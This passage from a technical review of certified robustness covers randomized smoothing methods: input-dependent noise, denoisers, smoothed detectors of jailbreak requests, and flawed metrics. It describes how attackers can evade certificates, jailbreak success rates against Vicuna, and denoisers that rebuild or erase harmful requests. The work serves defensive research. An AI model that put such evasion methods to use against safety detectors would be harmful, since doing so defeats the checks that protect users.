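Huang and colleagues compared AdaptDel with deletion at a fixed rate of 90%. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k in each group. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean certified radius in words, with a radius of zero for misclassified texts. Yelp contains reviews with one to five stars, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN contains reliable and unreliable news. The paper's main table mislabels two of the collections, so the table here uses the names from the paper's second table.

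| Collection | No smoothing | Fixed 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel enlarges the mean radius by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. On Yelp and IMDB, most of the gain comes from the longest quarter of the texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on the last two collections. For SpamAssassin, the paper also reports over 30 orders of magnitude more texts within the median certified region. This increase corresponds to only about five more edited words, since each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by over a million.

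The comparison also overstates how much of the gain comes from adapting to length. A fixed rate of 90% cannot certify a radius of more than six words, however clear the evidence, and the paper tests no higher fixed rate. AdaptDel deletes at least 90% of every text and more of long ones, so some of its advantage may come simply from deleting more. When the minimum rate rises to 95%, plain AdaptDel reaches a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin, close to that of AdaptDel+, and its accuracy is higher.

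Varying the minimum rate also shows which texts can tolerate more deletion.

| Minimum rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%, 0.16 | 94.6%, 0.34 | 98.2%, 0.53 |
| 70% | 65.3%, 0.41 | 91.3%, 1.01 | 98.0%, 1.61 |
| 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 |
| 95% | 48.4%, 1.41 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 97.7%, 11.58 |

IMDB and SpamAssassin texts have almost the same average length, 231 and 228 words. Raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% lowers accuracy by 9.4 points on IMDB but by only half a point on SpamAssassin. Spam probably contains many telltale words, whereas a film reviewer may mix praise and criticism and state the verdict only once. A rate based on length cannot reflect this difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that rates based on other features of the input could do better.

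### A separate noise level for each image

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) chooses σ for each image by maximizing its certified radius, since length can't guide the choice when all images are the same size. The method first finds the winning class at a starting noise level, then adjusts σ step by step to increase the radius for that class. It can add heavy noise to an image far from any class boundary, but adds little to one close to a boundary. This raised the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet, without retraining any network.

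When the noise level depends on the input, the usual certificate no longer holds, because an attacker who changes the input also changes its noise level. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base detector flags every value as harmful except those between 0.30 and 0.32. If the input 0 receives noise at σ = 1, fewer than 1% of its noisy copies fall in the gap, so p_A is 0.992 and the certified radius is 2.4. The attacker then changes the input to 0.31. At σ = 1, p_A would still be 0.992. But if the starting noise level is zero, which the method allows, the winning class at 0.31 is "safe". The method then picks a σ of a few thousandths, which keeps nearly all copies inside the gap, and the detector passes the input. The attacker has changed the input by only 0.31, far less than the certified radius.

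In the Gaussian proof, the ‖z‖² terms cancel only when both inputs have the same σ. Otherwise, the length of the noise vector reveals which σ produced it, and a worst-case base model can use this to give the two inputs different labels.

In high dimensions this length is very informative, because it varies by only about 0.7σ around σ√D. If two noise levels differ by a small fraction δ, the total variation distance between the two kinds of noise is approximately

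2Φ(δ√(D/2)) − 1,

even if the attacker hasn't changed the image at all. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.30 when σ differs by 1% and 0.95 when it differs by 5%. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a difference of 1% already gives 0.99.

A certificate that holds for all base models therefore requires σ to stay nearly constant across the certified region. Huang and colleagues report that in 2022 Súkeník and two co-authors derived a tight certificate for input-dependent Gaussian noise and found that high dimension limits how much σ can vary in practice. If σ can change by at most 1% over a distance of 0.5, the noise levels for two CIFAR-10 images at distance 10 can differ by at most about 22%, far less than the factor of two between the levels Cohen and colleagues tested.

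AdaptDel largely avoids this problem because an edit barely changes its deletion rate. Adding one word to a 1,000-word review changes the expected number of original words that remain by about 0.02, while that number varies randomly by almost five. AdaptDel+ is less safe because a single insertion can move a text into a group with a different k, and the certificate then has to allow for a jump in the rate.

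An operator can also set σ by image size without a new proof. An ℓ2 attack doesn't change the number of pixels, so the original and the attacked image get the same σ.

### Certificates that depend on earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues address the validity problem by storing every input with its predicted class and certified region, and adjusting new results so that regions with different classes never overlap. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different class, the system gives it the stored class and keeps its region within the stored one. If the new input lies outside the stored region but its own region overlaps it, the system shrinks the new region until the overlap disappears.

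In the example, this works if the system has already certified the input 0. The attacked input 0.31 falls within the stored region and is labeled "harmful". But if 0.31 arrives first, the system labels it safe and stores a tiny region around it. When 0 arrives later, the radius around 0 shrinks from 2.4 to about 0.3. A real attacker has no reason to submit the original input first, so the memory may contain nothing that could expose the attack. A standard certificate protects the original against such changes whether or not the system has processed it before.

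The method also requires more storage and computation as the number of inputs grows. Comparing each of a million inputs with all earlier ones takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. Separate servers would also have to share one memory to give consistent answers. Huang and colleagues add that errors may propagate, because each output depends on earlier ones. For example, if the system stores a wrong prediction, it gives that label to any later input inside the stored region.

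Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different predictions in their experiments, so the memory never reduced a radius. But ordinary test images usually lie much farther apart than their certified radii, so this result is little evidence about inputs that an attacker has deliberately placed close together. The reported gains in certified accuracy are therefore measured under a weaker guarantee than the one for fixed noise.

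### How much the best rate can achieve

A rate set for each input helps most when inputs differ widely in how much evidence they contain. It lets the operator delete more from a long email without also ruining a short review. But each input still has its own limit. In the model with K decisive words, a majority vote can certify d edits only if

β^d − β^K ≥ 1/2.

With a majority vote, the best β satisfies this for d up to about 0.23K, so each certified edit requires more than four decisive words, and no deletion rate can certify any edit when there are four or fewer. The rates of 82% and 98% in the earlier example are the best ones for K = 10 and K = 100. A threshold near zero would raise the limit on d toward K − 1, as it does under masking.

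## Repairing the noisy input before classifying it

Even with the best noise rate, the certified radius depends on how well the base model classifies noisy copies, and most models are not trained on such copies. An operator can retrain the model on them, but this requires access to its weights and, for images, usually a separate network for each noise level. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced an alternative for image classifiers. A denoiser turns each noisy copy into a plausible clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

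### Why the certificate still holds

Let D be the denoiser and f̂ the ordinary classifier. Together they form the base model,

f(z) = f̂(D(z)).

The denoiser and classifier together still output a score between 0 and 1, so the certificates apply unchanged, as Chen and colleagues point out for text. If the denoiser is randomized, f(z) is the classifier's average score over all possible repairs of z, which also lies between 0 and 1. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

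This argument requires the denoiser to work from the noisy copy alone. Suppose the denoiser could instead look up the submitted request and return it unchanged. The noise would then have no effect. If the detector flags the request, it flags every repaired copy, so p_A is 1 and the formula gives the largest possible radius. But if an attacker submits an edited request that the detector misses, the denoiser returns that edited request unchanged, and the detector misses every repaired copy.

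### What a denoiser can restore

A denoiser that sees only z cannot recover what the noise has erased. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no processing of z can increase the information it contains about x. For two inputs x and x′ with noisy copies z and z′, this means

TV(D(z), D(z′)) ≤ TV(z, z′).

Any test that tells the repaired copies apart can tell the noisy copies apart equally well, because we can run the denoiser on them first.

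What the denoiser adds is a guess based on its training data. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal denoiser with Bayes' rule:

P(x₀|z) ∝ p(x₀) · p(z|x₀).

Here p(x₀) is how common the text x₀ is, and p(z|x₀) is the probability that the noise turns x₀ into z. When a mask covers the word that distinguishes a request to "hack into" a corporate network from a request to "log into" it, p(z|x₀) is the same for both requests, so only their frequency matters. If "log into" is 50 times as common in this context, the denoiser writes "hack into" in about 2% of these copies. These guesses add the same amount to the smoothed scores of both requests, so they cannot widen the gap between them.

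Repair helps when enough evidence remains but the classifier can't use it. For example, if the mask covers "instructions" but leaves "hack" visible, a denoiser can easily restore a readable sentence. The detector then doesn't have to classify masked text, which it wasn't trained on.

### Repairing photographs

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so their training already covers a wide range of noise levels. At step t, such a model expects an image of the form

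√ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. The smoothing copy is x + σε. Multiplying it by √ᾱ_t gives exactly the expected form if

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t.

For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, the right step is the one where ᾱ_t = 0.8. The operator can change σ by picking a different step instead of training a new denoiser.

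Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a denoiser and a standard high-accuracy classifier without retraining either. This was 14 percentage points above the previous best result by any method and 30 points above earlier denoised smoothing. The noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% at this radius, and even their clean accuracy was at most 67%.

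### How much accuracy the base models had lost

Gaussian noise destroys the same information in both systems, so the 22-point gain from 49% to 71% must come from the base model. Much of the earlier loss therefore did not come from the noise itself. Some of the gain comes from a more accurate classifier, and the rest from better handling of noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows Carlini and colleagues' setup, uses a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean photographs correctly. Certified accuracy of 71% is about 18 points lower. That remaining loss includes the information the noise erased, the denoiser's mistakes, and images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly but by too small a margin to certify.

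A comparison on CIFAR-10 isolates the effect of training on noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists these certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5 in ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes.

| Noise and certificate | Base model trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, certificate by Lecuyer and colleagues | 10.6% | 55.7% |
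| Laplace noise, later certificate | 12.8% | 60.4% |
| Uniform noise | 10.2% | 69.8% |

Without noise training, the smoothed classifiers were barely better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. The lack of noise training therefore lowered accuracy by 45 to 60 percentage points here, far more than on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues had already trained their networks on noise.

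### Errors that the denoiser introduces

A repaired image can still differ from anything the classifier saw in training. Suppose that, given the noisy copy, a pixel was equally likely to have been black or white. A denoiser that minimizes mean squared error returns gray, which is wrong in both cases, while one that picks black or white gives a sharper image but is wrong half the time. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) calls repaired images with invented content "hallucinated". Its method uses the classifier's confidence to identify them, then fine-tunes the classifier on the remaining repaired images. The paper reports the best results among denoised-smoothing methods at every ℓ2 radius it tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

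*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch between repaired and clean images, and reports the best certified accuracies so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its base classifiers with a diffusion denoiser. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* takes a different approach, replacing much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification.

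Some methods denoise in several random steps, so they can repair the same noisy copy in different ways, classify each repair, and count each result as a vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, both for its own method and for an earlier one.

A two-class example shows how this can happen. If 80% of the repairs of every noisy copy get the correct label, a vote among five repairs is correct 94% of the time, which increases the standard Gaussian radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.42 to 0.79. A harder image might have a fifth of its noisy copies always labeled correctly after repair and the rest labeled correctly 40% of the time. Without voting, p_A is 0.52 and the prediction is correct. Voting lowers the 40% to 32% and p_A to 0.45, so the prediction becomes wrong.

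### Four denoisers for one safety detector

Chen and colleagues compared a diffusion language model with three chat models as denoisers for their detector based on Llama-3-8B. They told the chat models to restore the original text without answering or judging it. The table gives average certified radii in tokens, at β = 0.1 for noise on the whole prompt and β = 0.25 for noise after a fixed prefix.

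| Noise | Diffusion model | Vicuna | Llama-3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, whole prompt | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.76 |
| Replacement, whole prompt | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| Masking after the prefix | 6.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.30 |
| Replacement after the prefix | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.28 |

Vicuna often repeated its instructions instead of repairing the text, and Llama-3 sometimes wrote only "(no output)". The detector treats unclear text as safe, so it missed the harm in too many copies of each request to certify even one token. The noise and the detector were the same as in the first column, so the denoiser alone caused the zeros. Chen and colleagues suggest that small chat models need fine-tuning for this task.

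GPT-4o repaired masked text well but did badly when the noise had replaced words. It changed too many words, and often changed harmful ones into benign ones. At β = 0.1 and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the noise inserts any particular wrong token at a given position with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. By Bayes' rule, if the rest of the sentence is intact, a visible word is more likely original than inserted unless its probability in that context is below about 2.2 in a million. If "hack" has a probability of one in 10,000 at its position, the odds are about 45 to 1 that it is original, so a denoiser that replaces words merely because they are unusual removes evidence that the noise left intact.

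### Restoring harm that is no longer there

GPT-4o's average radius under masking is 2.76, which is larger than 2.12, the average of K − 1 from the annotated critical tokens. No radius at β = 0.1 can exceed 4, so at least eight of the 50 requests must have a radius of K or more. For these requests, the certificate covers edits that remove all the annotated evidence of harm.

Let c be the probability that GPT-4o rebuilds a harmful request from the remaining words when masks cover all K critical tokens, and suppose the detector recognizes the harm in every other copy. The clean score is then 1 − β^K(1 − c). After K substitutions, the certificate guarantees a score of

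1 − β^K(1 − c) − (1 − β^K) = cβ^K.

The radius therefore reaches K if c is at least τ/β^K. With Chen and colleagues' threshold and β = 0.1, very little guessing is enough to meet this condition.

| Critical tokens K | Smallest c that gives a radius of K |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046% |
| 2 | 0.46% |
| 3 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 46% |

For a request with two critical tokens, GPT-4o needs to guess a harmful meaning in only about one of every 217 copies in which masks hide both tokens. The instructions may have encouraged such guesses, because they include a warning that the request may be harmful and a worked example that restores a masked request for bomb-making instructions. The AdvBench requests may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since the collection is public.

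A radius of K guarantees false alarms for benign users. By the definition of K, some change of K tokens removes all evidence of harm from a request, but the certificate proves that the detector still flags the changed request. The larger radius in the table therefore does not show that the detector is better.

The opposite error is to restore a harmful request as a benign one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, their system changed "hack into" to "log into", and the chat model then explained how to log in. This error is safe when the chat model answers the repaired text, although the user gets an answer to a different question. But if a detector uses the repaired text to decide whether to pass on the original, it will miss the harmful request.

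A benign user with an unusual question faces a similar risk. If the noise hides the name of a rare disease, the denoiser may fill in a common one, and a chat model that reads only the repaired text will answer about the wrong disease. A detector avoids this if it uses the repaired text only to judge whether the request is harmful and passes the original wording to the chat model.

Tests that only count refusals cannot distinguish harmless replies from harmful ones. Chen and colleagues counted every reply without one of ten refusal phrases as a successful attack, so even a harmless explanation of how to log in would count. With noise and repair, Vicuna refused 86% to 98% of the time against attacks with optimized prompts. Against an attack that puts examples of compliance before the harmful request, it refused 66% of the time without a defense, but only 30% with masking and 16% with replacement.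 Some of the additional replies that weren't refusals may have been harmless answers to altered requests, and others may have been harmful.

### Filling masks with synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve the input's meaning by choosing the repairs more carefully. A language model first reduces the input to its most important words. The method then masks some of these, fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, and groups the resulting sentences by meaning. Only sentences in the largest group are used in the vote. CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the masks.

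The table compares both with masking alone. The tasks are classifying the sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2), classifying news articles by topic (AG News) and solving math word problems (GSM8K). Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 to measure the radii, which are counted in words, and Vicuna for the attack tests, which include clean accuracy.

| Method | Radius, SST-2 | Radius, AG News | Radius, GSM8K | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, AG News |
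|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 | 91.0% | 84.3% |

CluCERT also resisted two common attacks better than the other methods, although one attack still succeeded on 41.3% of the film reviews and 29.8% of the news articles. Its certified radii are less trustworthy, because the repair uses information that the noise is supposed to hide. The proof assumes that two inputs give the same repaired text whenever masks cover every word in which they differ. This would be true if the method guessed the missing words from context, but it replaces them with synonyms of the original words. A masked "hack" might become "break", whereas a masked "log" might become "sign". The repaired copies then reveal which word was masked, and the overlap the certificate depends on may disappear.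 Selecting sentences causes a similar problem, because whether a copy counts depends on the other copies in the sample and, in the experiments, on its similarity to the original input.

The formula also assumes too weak an attacker. In the standard bound, changing d words can lower the correct class's score by at most Δ, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ, which they approximate by the clean score. This assumes the changed words matter no more to the prediction than the others, but an attacker would change the words that matter most.

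Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy shows one word, and 16 of the words lead the model to the correct one of two classes. The clean score is then 0.8 and Δ is d/20. With γ = 0.8, the formula certifies seven changed words, but an attacker who changes seven of the 16 leaves only nine that support the correct class, and the vote flips. The standard bound certifies five. Even a corrected formula would cover only substitutions in the shortened text. Changing one word in the original may alter the language model's ranking of important words and so change the shortened text in several places.

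### Training a chat model to read incomplete requests

Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the chat model itself on masked requests, rather than adding a separate denoiser, so that it learns to infer the intent from the words that remain. The model ignores the hidden tokens of the user's message, so the visible ones keep their positions. The training requests came from 80% of AdvBench.

The paper reports that the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when 70% of the tokens were visible. The next table gives its results at several shares of visible tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The last two columns are upper limits we calculated from the paper's sample of 100,000 copies, one for the certification condition as printed and one for the condition a majority vote needs.

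| Visible tokens | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Limit, printed condition | Limit, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The limits in the last column follow from the share of copies an attacker can influence. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so it could flip the vote even if the model classifies every unattacked copy correctly. The paper's proof includes the condition that a majority vote needs, but the theorem and the algorithm use a weaker one.

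At 50% and 70%, the reported radii exceed even the limit for the printed condition. At 70%, another table gives average radii of 14 to 15 tokens, about twice that limit. The paper also defines accuracy on benign inputs as MMLU accuracy, yet reports it as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting. The low attack success rates may still be real, but the radii are not valid guarantees for the majority vote the paper describes.

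The paper allows the attacker to insert and delete text, but its proof compares two messages position by position. Even with the correct condition, the certificate would therefore cover only substitutions in the user's message.

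## A performance measure that a constant classifier can win

Smoothed classifiers are hard to rank because one may certify more inputs at small radii and another more at large ones. *MACER* (2020), which trains networks to have large certified radii, therefore also compared classifiers by a single number, the *average certified radius*. This is the mean certified radius over all test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

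Average certified radius soon became a common way to claim progress. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed the best results so far, and seven of those based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon the measure because a classifier that ignores its input can reach any average.

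### How a constant classifier gets a high score

The theorem states that for any target M, some constant classifier has an average certified radius above M if the operator draws enough noisy copies. The proof has four steps:

1. With K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the test inputs. Let the classifier always name that class.
2. On these inputs, every noisy copy gets the correct label, so p_A is 1. Only sampling limits the radius, and N copies at an error rate of α prove σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
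3. The classifier gets all other inputs wrong, and they count as zero. The average is therefore at least (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. The average exceeds M once N is larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

The last fraction is upside down in the paper. As printed, the formula would always give N = 2 at α = 0.001, but the theorem holds with the fraction corrected.

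With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, a constant classifier is right on 10% of the inputs. If we sample 100,000 noisy copies of each input, every correctly classified input has a radius of 3.8σ, so the average over all inputs is 0.38σ. More sampling raises the average very slowly, to 0.435σ with a million copies. At σ = 1, an average of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies. It is much easier to raise the average by adding noise. The constant classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on σ, so doubling σ doubles its average radius.

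The table compares it with a CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues trained on images with Gaussian noise.

| Measure | Trained network, σ = 1 | Constant, σ = 1 | Constant, σ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 51.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Certified at r = 0.5 | 36.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Certified at r = 1.0 | 23.8% | 10% | 10% |
| Certified at r = 2.0 | 6.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Average certified radius | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

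At σ = 2.25, the constant classifier beats both this network and the highest CIFAR-10 average the paper reports for any training method, 0.844. Certified accuracy at a single large radius can mislead in the same way, since the constant classifier also wins at r = 2.0.

The problem is worst when there are few classes. A constant classifier averages 1.9σ with two equally common classes but only 0.004σ with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

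The number of copies can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose there are two equally common classes and σ is 1. One classifier correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always right. The other always outputs the same class. Sun and colleagues calculated the first three rows below, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Noisy copies | Average, useful classifier | Average, constant classifier |
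|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| 200 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 1.91 |

The lead changes twice. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead, because the useful one can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

### Why the average favors easy images

The measure also distorts comparisons between real networks, because the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows fastest when p_A is close to 1. With 100,000 copies, raising an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

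Sun and colleagues compared plain Gaussian training with several methods that raise the average. SmoothAdv attacks the noisy images during training, Consistency encourages the same answer on all noisy copies of an image, SmoothMix calibrates the network's confidence, and CAT-RS uses different training losses for easy and hard images. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Its last column is the average training gradient of easy images (p_A above 0.5) divided by that of hard ones. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, so the ratio indicates roughly how much each easy image influences training compared with a hard one.

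| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 | Easy/hard gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 16.0% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 20.5% | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 4.28 |

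Compared with Gaussian training, all four methods certify at least ten percentage points more images at a radius of 1, which helps an operator who needs that radius. They also lower clean accuracy by three to eight points. They leave more images with a p_A near 1 and more with a p_A near 0. The average certified radius rises because the images with a p_A near 1 gain more radius than the others can lose.

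The paper concludes that all current methods reduce accuracy on hard images, but in its own results on ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS matched the clean accuracy of Gaussian training, 43.6%, and certified more images at every other radius in the table. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. In *MACER*'s own tests, its clean accuracy was higher than Gaussian training's in five of six settings. Sun and colleagues trained their Gaussian baseline for CIFAR-10 on four noisy copies of each image at a time, and it reached 81.3% at σ = 0.25, compared with 75% for the baseline in *MACER*.

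#### Training for a higher average

The average cannot serve directly as a training loss, because it depends on counting votes, and counts don't change smoothly with the network's weights. Sun and colleagues instead made three changes to Gaussian training that should raise it:

- Partway through training, they discarded the images with the lowest p_A. At σ = 1, only 58% of the training images remained.
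- They showed the network images with a large estimated radius more often.
- When the network labeled a noisy copy correctly, they searched for a noise vector of the same length that would make it fail. This gives easy images more influence on training.

The resulting networks averaged 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three usual noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. Only the lead at σ = 1 is clear. At σ = 0.25, three repeated runs averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training. By this measure, years of work on training methods had therefore improved results little more than deliberately focusing on easy images did.

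At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 59.3%, lower than for any method in the table above. Discarding hard images explains only some of these losses. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone raised the average from 0.486 to 0.515 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2%. Used alone, the search for harmful noise raised the average to 0.537 but lowered clean accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1, however, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

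### Measures that could replace the average

For a fixed number of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. This lets an operator choose a radius first, then look for the best classifier at that radius.

If the number of copies may vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, as a curve that shows, for each p between 0.5 and 1, the share of test inputs with a clean score of at least p. At a given noise level, a classifier with a larger share at every p is better for any number of copies. If two classifiers' curves cross, neither is better overall.

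An operator can also use the distribution to estimate certified accuracy for fewer copies without rerunning the network. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies and an error rate of 1% requires a p_A of about 0.81. For the network Sun and colleagues trained, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach this value. With 100,000 copies, the same network certifies 36.5% of images at that radius.

Here p_A has to be the score of the correct class. A constant classifier then has a flat curve at 10%, which makes it easy to recognize. If p_A were the score of the most frequent answer, whether right or wrong, the constant classifier would have a perfect curve.

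*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives one class a score of 0.75 on every input. It certifies every input with a radius of 0.67σ. In a test, the operator can count the radius of a wrong answer as zero, but in deployment nobody knows the correct class, so a certificate for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a correct answer.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the researchers who criticized the average, reports certified accuracy at each radius in its main tables and gives no average. The method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image. The separate figures show a trade-off that a single average would hide. On CIFAR-10, the method's clean accuracy is 70.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method with variable noise, but it certifies 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.2%.

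*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) introduces the Alternative Lebesgue Measure, which captures the size of the whole certified region. It is intended for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, where a single radius describes the region poorly. When the noise is equal in all directions, the measure reduces to the certified radius, so averaging it over a test set would favor constant classifiers in the same way.

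### Detectors that flag everything

A safety detector is naturally tested on how well it resists attacks on harmful requests. If the radius is averaged only over those requests, a detector that flags everything gets the best possible result. With the masking kernel and threshold of Chen and colleagues, this detector would have a radius of more than 90 tokens at β = 0.9, compared with an average of 0.12 for their detector based on Llama-3-8B. The difference in usefulness appears only in the *false-positive rate*, the share of benign requests flagged, which is 100% for the constant detector.

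The same applies to models that answer requests themselves. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies that a model which refuses a harmful request will keep refusing, no matter how an attacker changes the accompanying image within the certified radius. A model that refuses every request would have the largest radius that sampling can prove.

The operator has to measure the false-positive rate on the smoothed detector, because the base detector's rate can be much lower. Suppose the base detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the noisy copies of each benign request. The smoothed score is then 0.001, about 22 times Chen and colleagues' threshold, so the smoothed detector flags every benign request.

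Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a rate of 2% causes about 20 false alarms for every harmful request. Two detectors' radii can be compared only at the same false-positive rate, such as the 0.5% that Huang and colleagues set in their malware tests.

A false-positive rate is still needed alongside certified accuracy over both classes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy because a classifier that names the majority class gets credit only for answers that are both correct and certified. But if 80% of the test traffic is benign, a detector that always answers "benign" has a certified accuracy of 80% at every radius up to the sampling ceiling and catches no attacks. If 80% is malicious, a detector that always raises the alarm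 gets the same score.

### What a full report contains

An evaluation that a constant classifier cannot win needs several results side by side:

- certified accuracy at several radii, including small ones, with the share of each class in the test set
- clean accuracy, measured on the smoothed classifier
- clean and certified accuracy for each class, since a constant classifier scores 100% on one class and zero on the rest
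- for a detector, the false-positive rate at the same noise level and threshold as the radii, measured on benign inputs that include close neighbors of harmful ones
- the kernel, the noise rate or noise level, the noise used in training, the number of copies, the error rate and the threshold

Results for each class matter for useful classifiers too, because increasing noise can make a classifier stop predicting one class long before the others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this a serious fairness issue that researchers have to solve before smoothing is fully ready for practical use.

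Cullen and colleagues also ask for the computing time and memory that a certificate requires, and for information that helps readers interpret the radius in practice. A radius of 2 might contain all the other inputs in one dataset and none in another. The radius can also be compared with the size of realistic attacks. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, an attacker who changes each permitted feature of the network traffic by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 change of about 0.19 to 0.26. The certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover such an attack, so the paper also reports the share of samples whose radius is large enough to cover it.
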